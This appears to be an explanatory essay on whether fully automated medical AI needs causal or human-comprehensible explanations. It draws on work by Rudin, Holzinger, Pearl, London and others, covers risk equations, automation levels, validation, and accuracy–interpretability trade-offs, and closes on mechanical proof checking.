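# Full automation or human-comprehensible explanation: when AI results in medicine need a causal explanation

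## What counts as an explanation of an AI result, and what counts as full automation?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine is mostly software that takes in data about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or a doctor's notes, and returns a result relevant to their care, such as a diagnosis, the probability of a heart attack or a draft prescription. Developers rarely write the software's rules by hand. Instead, they fit a model to the records of past patients. The model is a mathematical function that may have anywhere from a dozen to many billions of adjustable numbers. People call a model a black box when it is too large for anyone to follow its calculations.

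People disagree about how much that matters. Some hold that a medical result needs reasons a person can understand, while others hold that careful testing is enough, especially where the aim is full automation and no person will weigh the reasons. The dispute is hard to follow partly because the terms are used inconsistently. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a specification from two international standards bodies, acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, and Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, finds no settled definition for explainability or any of its near-synonyms.

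### What "why" can ask

Suppose a program reports that a 58-year-old man has an 8% chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and his doctor asks why. She may want to know how the program arrived at 8%, what is endangering his arteries, or why an 8% risk is a reason to prescribe anything. The first question is about the software, the second about the man's body, and the third about the evidence and policy behind a treatment. A good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

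Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine and biomedical data science at Stanford, draws nearly the same distinctions in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). Engineers want to know how the model works, mainly so that they can debug it. Causal explainability concerns why the input yielded the output. Trust-inducing explainability is whatever people need to rely on a model and put it to use. Shah finds all three in the standard American equation for the risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease (ASCVD), which covers heart attacks and strokes caused by diseased arteries. The equation uses multiplication and addition to calculate risk from nine main inputs, including age, cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking. High cholesterol and high blood pressure cause heart attacks, and a clinician can act on the result by prescribing a cholesterol-lowering drug.

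Shah's kinds of explanation do not quite match the doctor's questions. He defines causal explanation in terms of the model's output, but his example is about the causes of heart disease. Trust is also weaker than justification, because people can trust something for bad reasons.

Even with a risk equation, a person can follow every step of the arithmetic and still not know which inputs are causes that treatment could change. The PREVENT equations have since replaced the one Shah described, as Khan and Eaton explain for the American Heart Association in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. The old equation had a coefficient for race that gave Black adults a higher baseline risk; the new ones leave out race and add kidney function, according to Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*. Both the old and new equations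 include age, which treatment can't change. They also include whether the patient takes blood-pressure drugs, but stopping those drugs to improve the score would not be sensible.

The justification for treating a patient is also separate from the risk calculation. Khan and Eaton write that, under the 2026 guideline, doctors should offer lipid-lowering drugs from a ten-year risk of 5%, and may reasonably do so from 3% after discussing it with the patient. The man at 8% therefore qualifies. Diao and colleagues estimated that switching equations at the old threshold of 7.5% reduced the number of US adults who take a statin (the usual cholesterol-lowering drug) or would get a recommendation for one by about 10.4 million. Lowering the threshold to 5%, with no change to the equation or to anyone's arteries, added about 7.4 million back.

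In other cases, the explanation of a model's prediction does not explain the patient's outcome at all. Shah cites a model for predicting deaths in hospital that relied on visits by a priest and on whether the next of kin had been given power of consent. An engineer would be right to include the priest's visits in an account of the model, but no one thinks they cause the deaths. Shah worries that a clinician who sees these inputs will reject an accurate model, even though its prediction was a good reason to call the family.

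### Explanations of a model and explanations of a patient

A model explanation describes how a model got from its input to its output. A causal explanation identifies what brought about a result, such that changing the cause would change the result. It must specify which result it explains, because something can be a cause of the model's output without being a cause of the patient's condition. For example, deleting a priest's visit from a patient's record lowers the predicted risk of death, but keeping the priest off the ward would not prevent the death.

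There are two ways to get an explanation of a model. One is to build an interpretable model, such as the ASCVD equation, that is simple enough for a person to follow how it works. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes such a model as "constrained in model form". For example, it may use only a few variables, or its output may have to rise whenever a certain variable rises. The other way is to produce a post hoc explanation of a black box, a model that people cannot understand directly. This is often a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near a single case and reports which features carried the most weight there. For images, the explanation is usually a heat map of the regions that counted most.

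A post hoc explanation can sound plausible but lack fidelity, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. Rudin argues that fidelity can never be perfect, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself and make the black box unnecessary. Even an explanation that matches most of the model's outputs can misdescribe how it calculated them. In her example from criminal justice, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Because both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, an explanation that used race could reproduce most of the predictions, even though the model doesn't use race.

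An explanation that accurately describes a model may still be wrong about the patient. Hildt describes a study in which three neural networks sorted brain scans into four grades of dementia, each with an accuracy above 82%. LIME identified partly different brain areas for each network. Each set of areas may accurately describe its own network, but none can be taken as an explanation of the disease, because a patient's brain is the same whichever network reads the scan. Some hospitals now display a warning about this. Liu, Chen and Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, describe a model at Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan that predicts dangerous falls in blood pressure during dialysis. Clinicians see how much each input contributed to the prediction, with a notice that contributions are not causes. For AI that writes text, Liu, Chen and Ko think traceable sources are often a better form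 of explanation. These would let the reader check a statement but would not show how the model produced it.

Researchers disagree about whether medicine could do without post hoc explanations altogether. Rudin reports that she has yet to find a high-stakes application that needs a black box. Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, replies that her advice would mean giving up the best-performing methods. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, like those in a risk equation, where she finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models. For images, she grants that deep learning brought large gains, and argues only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing those gains.

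### Explainability and causability

An explanation can be faithful without helping its reader understand the result. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes explainability from causability. Explainability is a system's technical capacity to highlight the parts of the input or the model that contributed to a result. Causability is the extent to which an explanation gives a particular user causal understanding, effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily, in a given context. This wording follows the definition of usability in software design. Holzinger and colleagues also wanted a scale to measure causability, which later became the System Causability Scale. If a radiologist understands a heat map that confuses a family doctor, its explainability is the same for both, but its causability is much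 higher for the radiologist.

The ISO/IEC specification separates the two less neatly. It defines explainability as a property of the system that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. Under both definitions, the reasons explain only what the software did, and a doctor usually wants more than that.

Holzinger and colleagues give an example of a fuller explanation, in which they asked a pathologist to explain a diagnosis of inflamed fatty liver from a biopsy. He listed fat in about 30% of the tissue, swollen liver cells containing clumps of protein, white blood cells gathered around them, and some scarring. He took the pattern to be the alcoholic form of the disease and ended his report with a question about the patient's drinking. A heat map of that slide could at best have coloured in the swollen cells. The pathologist inferred the role of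 alcohol, which is not visible on the slide, from a causal model of liver disease he had acquired over years of practice. Holzinger and colleagues point out that most machine-learning systems contain no such model, so somebody has to connect what the system highlights to what the expert knows about causes.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for distinguishing correlation from causation, which medical authors have adopted. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels.

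1. Association, written P(y|x): the probability of y given that we observe x. How likely is a heart attack in a patient whose blood pressure is high?
2. Intervention, written P(y|do(x)): the probability of y if we step in and set x. How likely is a heart attack if we bring this patient's blood pressure down with a drug?
3. Counterfactual, written P(y_x|x′,y′): the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ are what actually happened. This patient went without the drug and had a heart attack; would she have escaped it on the drug?

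Information from a lower level does not in general settle a question at a higher one. In the priest example, P(death|visit) is high in the hospital's records, but P(death|do(visit)), the death rate if the hospital sent priests to beds at random, would presumably be no higher than usual. The records alone cannot show this, because the association between visits and deaths would look the same whether priests were lethal or dying patients sent for them. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) gives the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, by which two causal models can agree on everything at one level and disagree at the next. Experiments cannot in general settle questions at the top level either, because, as Pearl notes, a researcher cannot take people who have had a drug and rerun the same period without it.

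Getting from the first level to the second takes either a randomised trial or assumptions about what causes what. If the severity of illness, z, is the only thing that affects both the visits and the deaths, then

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z).

The formula compares visited and unvisited patients who are equally ill, then averages the results across grades of illness, weighted by how common each grade is. The apparent effect of the priest should then disappear. This answer depends on the assumption that severity is the only factor that needs adjusting for, which the records cannot confirm.

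Most diagnostic and risk models use supervised learning, fitting inputs to known answers, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning at the level of association. Pearl argues that more data of the same kind does not move a system beyond that level. The limit comes from the kind of information a system learns from, not its size, so a language model whose training text includes reports of drug trials has had some second-level information to learn from. Whether it uses that information properly has to be tested.

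### How often the result is right

Sensitivity is the share of ill people a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are ill, and negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who are healthy.

Liu and colleagues report that the dialysis model predicts a fall in blood pressure within the next hour with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.858 each. The developers chose the cut-off to balance the two; a lower one would catch more falls but raise more false alarms. The share of alarms that are right, called the positive predictive value, also depends on how common the event is. Suppose a fall follows one prediction in ten. Out of 1,000 predictions, the model flags 86 of the 100 that precede a fall and wrongly flags 128 of the other 900, so about 40% of its alarms are right. If a fall follows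 only one prediction in a hundred, the same sensitivity and specificity make about 6% of the alarms right. Shah says a clinician needs to know only that a death prediction was correct nine times out of the last ten, which is a positive predictive value of 90%.

All these figures describe how often the model's outputs match outcomes, and anyone can measure them without knowing how the model works. They hold for the patients in the test. External validation checks whether they also hold for other patients, by testing the model on patients from places or periods not used to build it.

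### Where full automation begins

In decision support the system advises and a person decides. In full automation the system's result takes effect without a person authorising that particular case. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, divide the ground between them into five levels. For a statin prescription the levels might run like this:

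| Level | Liu and Liu's name for it | What the software might do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Display the patient's cholesterol history |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend a statin, which the doctor then prescribes or not |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the prescription and hold it until the doctor authorises it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Issue the prescription itself for patients who meet set conditions |
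| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Follow the patient for months, changing drug and dose as results come in |

Full automation begins at A3, where an action can go ahead without a person's explicit, informed authorisation for the case at hand. A2 still requires that authorisation. Other recent scales draw a line at the same place. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a general framework for AI agents, separates acting with approval from acting within a mandate. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* calls the move from advice to delegated execution the critical transition. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 8,532 registered studies, reserves its top level for systems that adjust a drug infusion or a ventilator without authorisation for each adjustment. This agreement suggests that the line is a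 natural one to draw, but it is not evidence that danger rises sharply there. Liu and Liu themselves want independent tests of whether different people would classify the same system in the same way.

The levels apply to individual actions within a workflow, so one product can operate at several levels. The same program might send appointment reminders at A3 and propose dose changes at A1. The level can also vary by patient. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) argues for letting AI handle some cases alone while it only supports clinicians in others. Even at A3, people still set the conditions, watch the results and take over cases that fall outside the limits.

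Authority to act at A3 would have to be "earned through evidence" under the American Medical Association's framework of October 2026, as Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. The framework's four headings (function, evidence and risk, authority and oversight, and accountability) do not include explanation.

A2 can be automation in practice. A doctor who approves the fortieth prepared prescription of the afternoon has authorised it, but the software may in effect have made the decision if she is subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led one to reject it. At A2 there is at least a clinician to read an explanation. At A3, where some systems already operate, no clinician is looking at the case when the action takes effect, so there is nobody in whom causability could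 be measured at that moment.

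## Why might a fully automated system need no explanation?

If no clinician reads an explanation before software acts on a patient, it is tempting to conclude that the software need not produce one. The argument has four premises:

1. An explanation of a result is useful because it helps a person decide what to do about that result.
2. In full automation, no person decides what to do about the individual result.
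3. Testing can establish whether the results are good enough to act on, without anyone explaining them.
4. Explanations cost something, whether money, time or accuracy.

If all four hold, explaining the results of a fully automated system has a cost but no benefit.

This argument is a reconstruction, though parts of it are common. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) lists two of them among the criticisms it responds to: that evidence-based assessment is the proper way to evaluate medical AI, and that medicine cannot trade performance for explainability. But none of the authors discussed here defends all four premises together, and some who think testing is enough would reject the conclusion.

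### The nearest real positions

The closest argument that a fully automated system needs no explanation comes from Rosenfeld and Richardson's *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019), a survey of robots and software that work alongside people. They think the need for explanation depends on how the person and the machine share control. If a person steers a robot remotely, the robot only carries out that person's choices, so there is nothing to explain. If the robot has full control, they see no need for explanation either, "particularly if the reason for the decision is obvious". The need is greatest in between, where the machine advises and a person makes the final decision, as in medical diagnosis. But their example of full control is a program that makes recommendations by a well-established method, where a mistake usually has minor consequences. They also accept that explanations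 of a diagnostic system could teach researchers about disease, even if its users were happy to trust it without them.

People who defend black boxes in medicine often assume that a clinician will still make the decision. Nigam Shah thinks that "judicious testing should be enough" for medical AI. Yet he told Stanford HAI that the law should require a causal explanation when a model automatically denies someone a job, bail, a loan, housing or a place in a health care programme. In 2021, he was less worried about medicine because he thought its models rarely made decisions automatically. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers and found no consensus and no trend over time. They find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against black boxes that only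 advise. They complain that many critics treat an unexplained model as if it made decisions automatically. Defenders can make a similar mistake, because a good argument for a black box that advises a doctor does not by itself justify one that acts alone.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, gives some unintended support to the argument for full automation. He argues that a system's accuracy is a poor guide to outcomes because a person usually decides whether to follow its advice. In experiments he cites, people often ignored advice that was better than their own judgement or followed advice that was worse. With full automation, nobody makes that choice, so the final decision is right as often as the system is. Buijsman thinks high-risk systems are unlikely to act directly on people, but some medical systems already do.

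### What automation leaves for an explanation to do

Explanations do more than help someone decide a case. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, cite a list of four purposes: justifying decisions, giving users control, improving the model and gaining new insights. Only user control clearly requires somebody to be there when the system acts. Developers can use explanations to find faults, and researchers can use them to learn about disease. Patients, relatives and inspectors may want reasons too. Full automation therefore removes only the need to produce an explanation with every result for someone to read before the system acts. Developers can examine a sample of results later, at much lower cost.

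Developers can sometimes diagnose a fault without an explanation. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software took the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. The error suggests the cause, since the moon and the light have a similar shape and colour. He expects most errors to be harder to diagnose and thinks explanations would help with those. But he admits that developers who know the cause often can do little besides retrain the system on different data.

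Full automation also requires at least one person to decide whether to use the system. Suppose a hospital lets software prescribe statins automatically to 20,000 patients. A committee has to decide to switch the software on, even though nobody decides the individual cases. The committee needs good reason to expect that the software will prescribe well, and the main dispute is over whether test results are enough.

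### Which problems have a complete specification?

The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017 that people need explanations when a problem is incompletely specified, meaning that the system's objective and tests leave out something people care about. They distinguished this from uncertainty. A model may give a probability that a shadow on a scan is a tumour, and anyone can check how good its probabilities are. But a probability can't make up for its developers never having decided whether to count a tiny tumour that will never do any harm.

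Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe two cases in which Doshi-Velez and Kim considered explanations unnecessary. In the first, mistakes have no significant consequences. In the second, researchers have studied the problem so thoroughly, and the system has worked so well in practice, that people trust it even though it isn't perfect. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples were ad servers, machines that sort letters by postcode, and systems that keep aircraft from colliding. Letter sorting fits the first case because a missorted letter just arrives late, but collision avoidance has to fit the second because a collision can kill hundreds of people.

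All of these systems produce their output without human intervention, but that is not why they need no explanation, since an automated system for a badly specified problem would still need one. Mucsányi and colleagues also object that the list leaves out who wants the explanation. An engineer debugging a mail-sorting machine wants to know how it works, even if the people who post letters don't care.

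Arithmetic is a clearer exception. Hildt observes that "the machine calculated it" is a good explanation of the answer to 32,984 × 5,398, because we know the rules of multiplication. It is a poor explanation of a neural network's output, which even its developers cannot trace. The rules also determine the right answer to the multiplication, whether a person or a machine does the calculation.

Medical problems can lack a settled right answer even when they seem to have one. Acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function, has a widely accepted international definition, but a review that Pierce and colleagues describe found 44 different definitions among models built to predict it. Most left out urine output, the part of the international definition that best predicts prognosis. Even "patient weight" could mean the measured weight, an estimate, or the ideal weight for a person of that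 age and sex. Two such models could therefore each be 90% accurate while predicting different conditions.

A hospital can learn little from test results for a system like this until it knows exactly what the system's output means. Pierce and colleagues call this clarity semantic transparency and would make it compulsory. It requires careful documentation of the terms. A heat map or a list of influential inputs would not provide it.

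Testing has other limits. Rosenfeld and Richardson repeat Doshi-Velez and Kim's point that designers cannot test a system in every situation it will meet, because they cannot foresee them all. *When Doctors and AI Interact*, which sets out four arguments against full automation in medicine, points out that malware can alter the data a system works from. Testing a system on genuine scans doesn't show how it will handle forged ones. An explanation might not help much either, since a heat map would presumably just highlight the forged tumour.

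### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known defence of testing in 2019, when he argued that medicine has always managed without the explanations critics want from AI. Pierce and colleagues quote his remark that the ability to intervene often "precedes our ability to understand why interventions work". Doctors relied on aspirin before they knew how it worked, and citrus fruit protected sailors from scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamin C.

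London also argues that hospitals have a duty not to harm patients by choosing a less accurate model because they can explain it. With such a model, a hospital will miss some diseases and send some healthy people for needless tests. So where medicine doesn't understand the underlying causes, he thinks accuracy should come first. He would still restrict each system to specific tasks for which studies have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

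London's point about medicine's ignorance concerns causal explanations of the patient's condition. According to *“Just” accuracy?*, he takes from Aristotle the idea that an explanation derives a particular case from general claims about its causes, and few doctors could explain a prescription in that sense. A model explanation, such as a list of the inputs that counted most, is much more modest. London has a separate worry about model explanations, which Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021) report in *Machine learning in medicine*, their reply to him. He thinks, they say, that interpretability can sometimes deceive or do harm.

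Shah makes the same comparison with drugs. He says that doctors routinely prescribe about 4,900 of them, and that we don't fully know how most of them work. We use them because randomised trials have convinced us that they help. He also compares medical AI to a weather forecast. If the forecast is right, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella doesn't need to know what causes the rain.

Reasoning from a mechanism can even lead doctors to the wrong treatment. Dopamine makes the kidneys produce more urine, so doctors used to give it to patients to prevent acute kidney injury. Pierce and colleagues report that doctors abandoned the practice after randomised trials linked it to more deaths and more kidney injury. Requiring a causal explanation would not have prevented the mistake, because doctors already had one.

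The comparison with drugs is incomplete, though, because diagnostic models are not usually tested the way drugs are. A drug trial tests what Pearl calls intervention: researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, and compare what happens to them. The usual test of a diagnostic model only compares its outputs with known answers, which measures what he calls association. A model can be right about who has a disease without patients being any better off when it acts. To meet the standard Shah sets for drugs, researchers would have to assign some patients to the automated system and others to usual care.

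The weather forecast is also easier to check than a medical prediction. A forecast doesn't change the weather, so everyone can see the next day whether it was right. But if software predicts a stroke and starts a drug, and no stroke follows, nobody can tell from that one patient whether the prediction was wrong or the drug worked.

Carissa Véliz and colleagues (2021), whom Pierce and colleagues cite, add that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they take in new data. Developers can avoid this problem by freezing a model before they test it. Véliz and colleagues also point out that how aspirin works is a fact of nature, whereas how an algorithm works depends on the people who build it. This is harder to answer, because a hospital can often choose a model that is easier to understand, an option nobody had with aspirin.

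### Reliability as a reason to trust a result

In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma offered a philosophical basis for relying on testing. They call it computational reliabilism. It is a version of reliabilism, the view that a person has good reason to believe something if a reliable process produced the belief, even if she cannot say why it is true. Buijsman explains that, on this view, a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose from an AI system without knowing how the system arrived at it, as long as the system's results are trustworthy most of the time.

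Durán judges a system's reliability by formal checks on the software, the competence of the experts involved and the research culture behind it, as well as by its test scores. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on its test data but would still fail Durán and Jongsma's standard, because experts have good reason to think that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

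This makes the theory more sensible, but it also weakens the claim that testing can replace explanation. To reject the face system, experts have to know that it works from faces, which is easy when faces are the only input. If a system reads a patient's whole medical record, experts need a model explanation to tell them roughly which parts of the record affect its output before they can judge whether it relies on sensible indicators. Durán and Jongsma don't want to abolish explanation either. Pierce and colleagues quote their view that giving it up altogether "defeats much of the purpose of implementing AI in medical practice".

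Buijsman also distinguishes having good reason to believe a result from having good reason to act on it. He discusses a 2020 paper by Maya Krishnan, which considers three reasons why someone might demand an explanation before acting. First, they may want a justification, which Krishnan thinks reliability provides. Second, they may want to prevent discrimination, which Krishnan would do by comparing outcomes across groups. Third, they may need to reconcile the system's judgement with their own. Full automation removes this third need because no person is making a separate judgement.

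The evidence on discrimination partly supports Krishnan, because it shows that testing can expose bias in a black box. Yoon and colleagues describe how Obermeyer and his co-authors found bias against Black patients in a commercial algorithm that American health insurers applied to millions of people a year. Obermeyer's team used large, detailed data sets and some ingenuity, without seeing how the algorithm reached its results. But Yoon and colleagues argue that an interpretable algorithm would have made the work much easier, and that less persistent researchers might have missed the bias.

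### Do machines face a higher standard than doctors?

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers, possibly because they overestimate how well humans can explain themselves. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence—Driven Symptom Checker*, report the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI systems need no explanations because humans cannot explain their own neural processes. They also cite a study in which half of the medical students relied on intuition when diagnosing. Holzinger and colleagues, who want AI to give doctors more causal understanding, concede that experts often cannot explain their decisions.

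Blackman and Veerapen point out that doctors already treat patients whose diagnosis explains very little, such as an idiopathic illness, which has no known cause, or a diagnosis by exclusion, which is what remains after doctors have ruled out everything else. They found no literature on whether patients can give informed consent after such a diagnosis, and they suspect a double standard.

Hinton's comparison mixes up two levels of explanation. A doctor's colleagues ask what she found and why it led her to that diagnosis, not which of her neurons fired. They can check much of what she tells them; if she says that the patient's breathing was faint on the left side, someone else can listen. She may be wrong about how she reached the diagnosis, but others can still criticize her reasons, and Buijsman thinks this is why people explain themselves when the stakes are high. Zerilli and colleagues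 would ask machines for the same kind of reasons that people give one another.

Doctors and software also differ in ways that could justify different standards. Yoon and colleagues stress that decision-making software replaces a doctor, unlike a drug, which a doctor chooses to prescribe. A fault in a widely used model can affect patients in hundreds of hospitals, while one doctor's bad habit affects her own patients. On the other hand, developers can test a model on 100,000 old cases before it treats anyone, which no hospital can do with a doctor. The charge of a double standard is therefore strong against people who reject every system that gives no explanation, but weak against people who want more evidence for software than for a single doctor.

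### Statistics and mechanisms

London's critics in the philosophy of science think medicine needs something more than good test results. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026) reviews the work of Florian Boge and Axel Mosig, who hold medical explanations to the same standard as other scientific explanations. On their view, an explanation should propose a causal hypothesis that researchers can test and might find to be false. A heat map of a tumour does not do this until somebody states how the highlighted cells relate to the disease. This is a good standard for judging an explanation, but it doesn't imply that every automated result needs an explanation.

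Federica Russo and Jon Williamson's account of causation bears more directly on testing. As Mattioli and Pelillo summarize it, a causal claim needs both statistical evidence that the cause and effect go together and evidence of a mechanism connecting them. Statistics alone may reflect only a correlation, and a mechanism alone may not work as expected, as with dopamine.

How much causal explanation an automated system needs depends on what it does. A system that reports signs of disease in a photograph of the retina makes no claim about causes, but one that prescribes a statin relies on the causal claim that the drug will lower the patient's risk. The evidence for that claim comes from research on statins, and the relevant mechanism is the drug's effect on cholesterol. The software only has to apply that research to the right patients.

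A hospital that installs the system relies on another causal claim, that its patients will do better with the system than without it. Trials elsewhere provide statistical evidence for this claim. Knowing how the system gets its results would provide evidence of a mechanism and help the hospital judge whether those results will hold for its own scanners and patients. A strict version of Russo and Williamson's thesis, which required knowing the mechanism, would rule out a lot of good medicine, including aspirin for most of its history. A milder version asks only for good reason to think that some mechanism exists, and a well-run randomised trial can provide that reason.

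Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023) take a stricter view in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*. They define scientific validity as a proven link between a system's output and the patient's condition, and say that nobody can demonstrate it for a black box. This seems too strong, because external validation can establish a statistical link, though it cannot answer their further question of why the system works in general.

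They also distinguish software that automates a proven method from software that introduces a new one. Pathologists already measure how fast a tumour is growing by staining for a protein called Ki-67 and counting the share of tumour cells that take up the stain. Earlier studies have established why this count matters, so software that does the counting only has to mark the cells it counted so that someone can check them. No such studies support software that predicts a tumour's genetic mutations from its appearance. The case for full automation without explanation is therefore much stronger for the cell counter.

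Pierce and colleagues offer a compromise between London and his critics. They think accuracy is usually enough for treating today's patient, but that medicine also needs to find out the causes to help future patients. A doctor in a busy intensive care unit has good reason to follow a system that is more accurate than her other tools, even if the theory behind it later turns out to be wrong. However, a system's accuracy is measured on a group of patients in particular circumstances. When those circumstances change, as when another hospital adopts the system, people can predict what will happen only if they understand the causes.

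The later history of scurvy, the kind of example London uses, supports them. In the 1860s the Royal Navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy broke out again on an Arctic expedition in the 1870s. The lemons had worked, but nobody knew which property of the fruit they had to preserve.

Full automation could make it harder to look after future patients. A pathologist who examines slides every day may notice an odd recurring pattern and wonder about its cause. In a fully automated laboratory, nobody will notice the pattern unless the laboratory pays someone to look.

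Mattioli and Pelillo conclude that the kind of explanation should depend on the task. They think a list of influential inputs may be enough to communicate a risk, while a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs a mechanism or a counterfactual. They also want patients to be able to trust their doctors to interpret AI outputs, doctors to be able to trust the tools, and institutions to be able to trust that the tools meet ethical and professional standards. Full automation removes the doctor who interprets the output, so more depends on the institution's reasons for trusting the system.

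### Does explanation cost accuracy?

The remaining premise is that explanations cost something. The cost that matters most to London is accuracy, and Blackman and Veerapen have a short mathematical argument that such a cost is possible but a gain is not. Let A be the set of all models that could do a task, let E be the subset that people can understand, and let P(f) be the performance of a model f. Then

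max P(f) over f in E ≤ max P(f) over f in A.

Explainable models are a subset of all models, so allowing only explainable ones cannot raise the best achievable performance and may lower it.

The best model of any kind is at least as accurate as the best simpler model, but the two may be equally accurate, in which case restricting developers to simpler models loses no accuracy. Developers also never find the best possible model, because they have limited data and choose the model that does best on those data. The more models they can choose from, the greater the danger of picking one that fits chance patterns in the data and does worse on new patients. Restricting them to simpler models therefore sometimes leads them to a better choice.

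Blackman and Veerapen reply that developers can guard against this by holding back some of their data for testing. That helps, but the held-back data usually come from the same hospitals as the rest. The argument also doesn't apply to post hoc explanations, which don't change the model and so don't make it less accurate, though they cost money, take computing time, and may mislead people.

How much accuracy a model loses by being explainable is an empirical question. In 2019 Holzinger and colleagues described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. They also reported work by Rich Caruana and colleagues on an interpretable model that adds up the effects of each variable and of some pairs of variables. It could be used with hundreds of thousands of patients and thousands of variables, and was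 about as accurate as the best black boxes. Buijsman cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear trade-off. Yoon and colleagues describe models in genomics that became more interpretable and more accurate within a few years.

Interpretable models are not always easy to understand. Rosenfeld and Richardson note that a decision tree with hundreds of branches is often more accurate than a small one, but is too large for anyone to follow. A developer who has to keep the tree small enough to read may lose some accuracy, even when the alternative is a larger tree and not a black box.

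Images are the hardest case for interpretable models. When Holzinger objected that Rudin's advice would mean giving up the best-performing methods, he had in mind systems such as a neural network for skin conditions. The network learned from only the pixels and disease names of about 130,000 clinical images, covering some 2,000 diseases, and it matched dermatologists. Caruana's method works well when each variable means something to a doctor, such as age or blood pressure, but a single pixel does not, so a list of the separate effects of a million pixels would not be an explanation. The same problem applies to the large language models that now process doctors' notes. The studies Buijsman cites are too old to settle how much accuracy an interpretable substitute for these language models would lose.

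Holzinger suggests pairing the black box with a decision tree that experts help to build from the features they use themselves. Developers would compare the two models to see how reliable the black box is. A fully automated system could use such a tree as a safeguard, acting alone when the models agree and sending the patient to a doctor when they don't. This may be unnecessary for a statin prescription, which depends on about a dozen numbers and a published threshold. A hospital that automated the decision with an ordinary risk equation would probably lose little or no accuracy, and anyone could check the working afterwards.

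## How can a system be shown to be safe without explaining its results?

Most automated systems are harder to check than a risk equation with a published threshold. Those that already diagnose, discharge or prescribe for patients mostly work from photographs and X-rays, and nobody can redo their calculations by hand. Regulators and hospitals therefore need other evidence that a system is safe. They can check each result mechanically, compare the results with the correct answers in a trial, or monitor the system once it is in use. Few medical results can be checked mechanically, so medicine relies mostly on trials and monitoring.

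### Checking results that nobody understands

Mechanical checking works best in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by one of its AI models. About 45% of them came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A small program called the kernel checks that every step in such code follows from the axioms, whether or not any person can understand the argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes an extreme case, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to digest. The day after the announcement, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the check and declared full confidence in the proof.

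With a proof checker, people don't have to follow the argument, but someone still has to understand what the code proves. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this statement, but it wouldn't warn anyone that the statement is the wrong one. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the checked code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution.

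A diagnosis has no such checker. The kernel can verify a proof from the proof alone, but a photograph of a mole isn't enough to confirm whether the mole is cancerous. That takes a biopsy, and if a hospital did one on every patient, there would be little reason to use the software.

Computers can still check parts of the process. IDx-DR, a program that reads photographs of the retina, first tests whether the pictures are good enough and prompts for new ones if they aren't. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that an acne app on trial in Utah can choose only from eight creams and gels. A simple rule can block any prescription outside that list, but it cannot check whether the patient's spots are acne.

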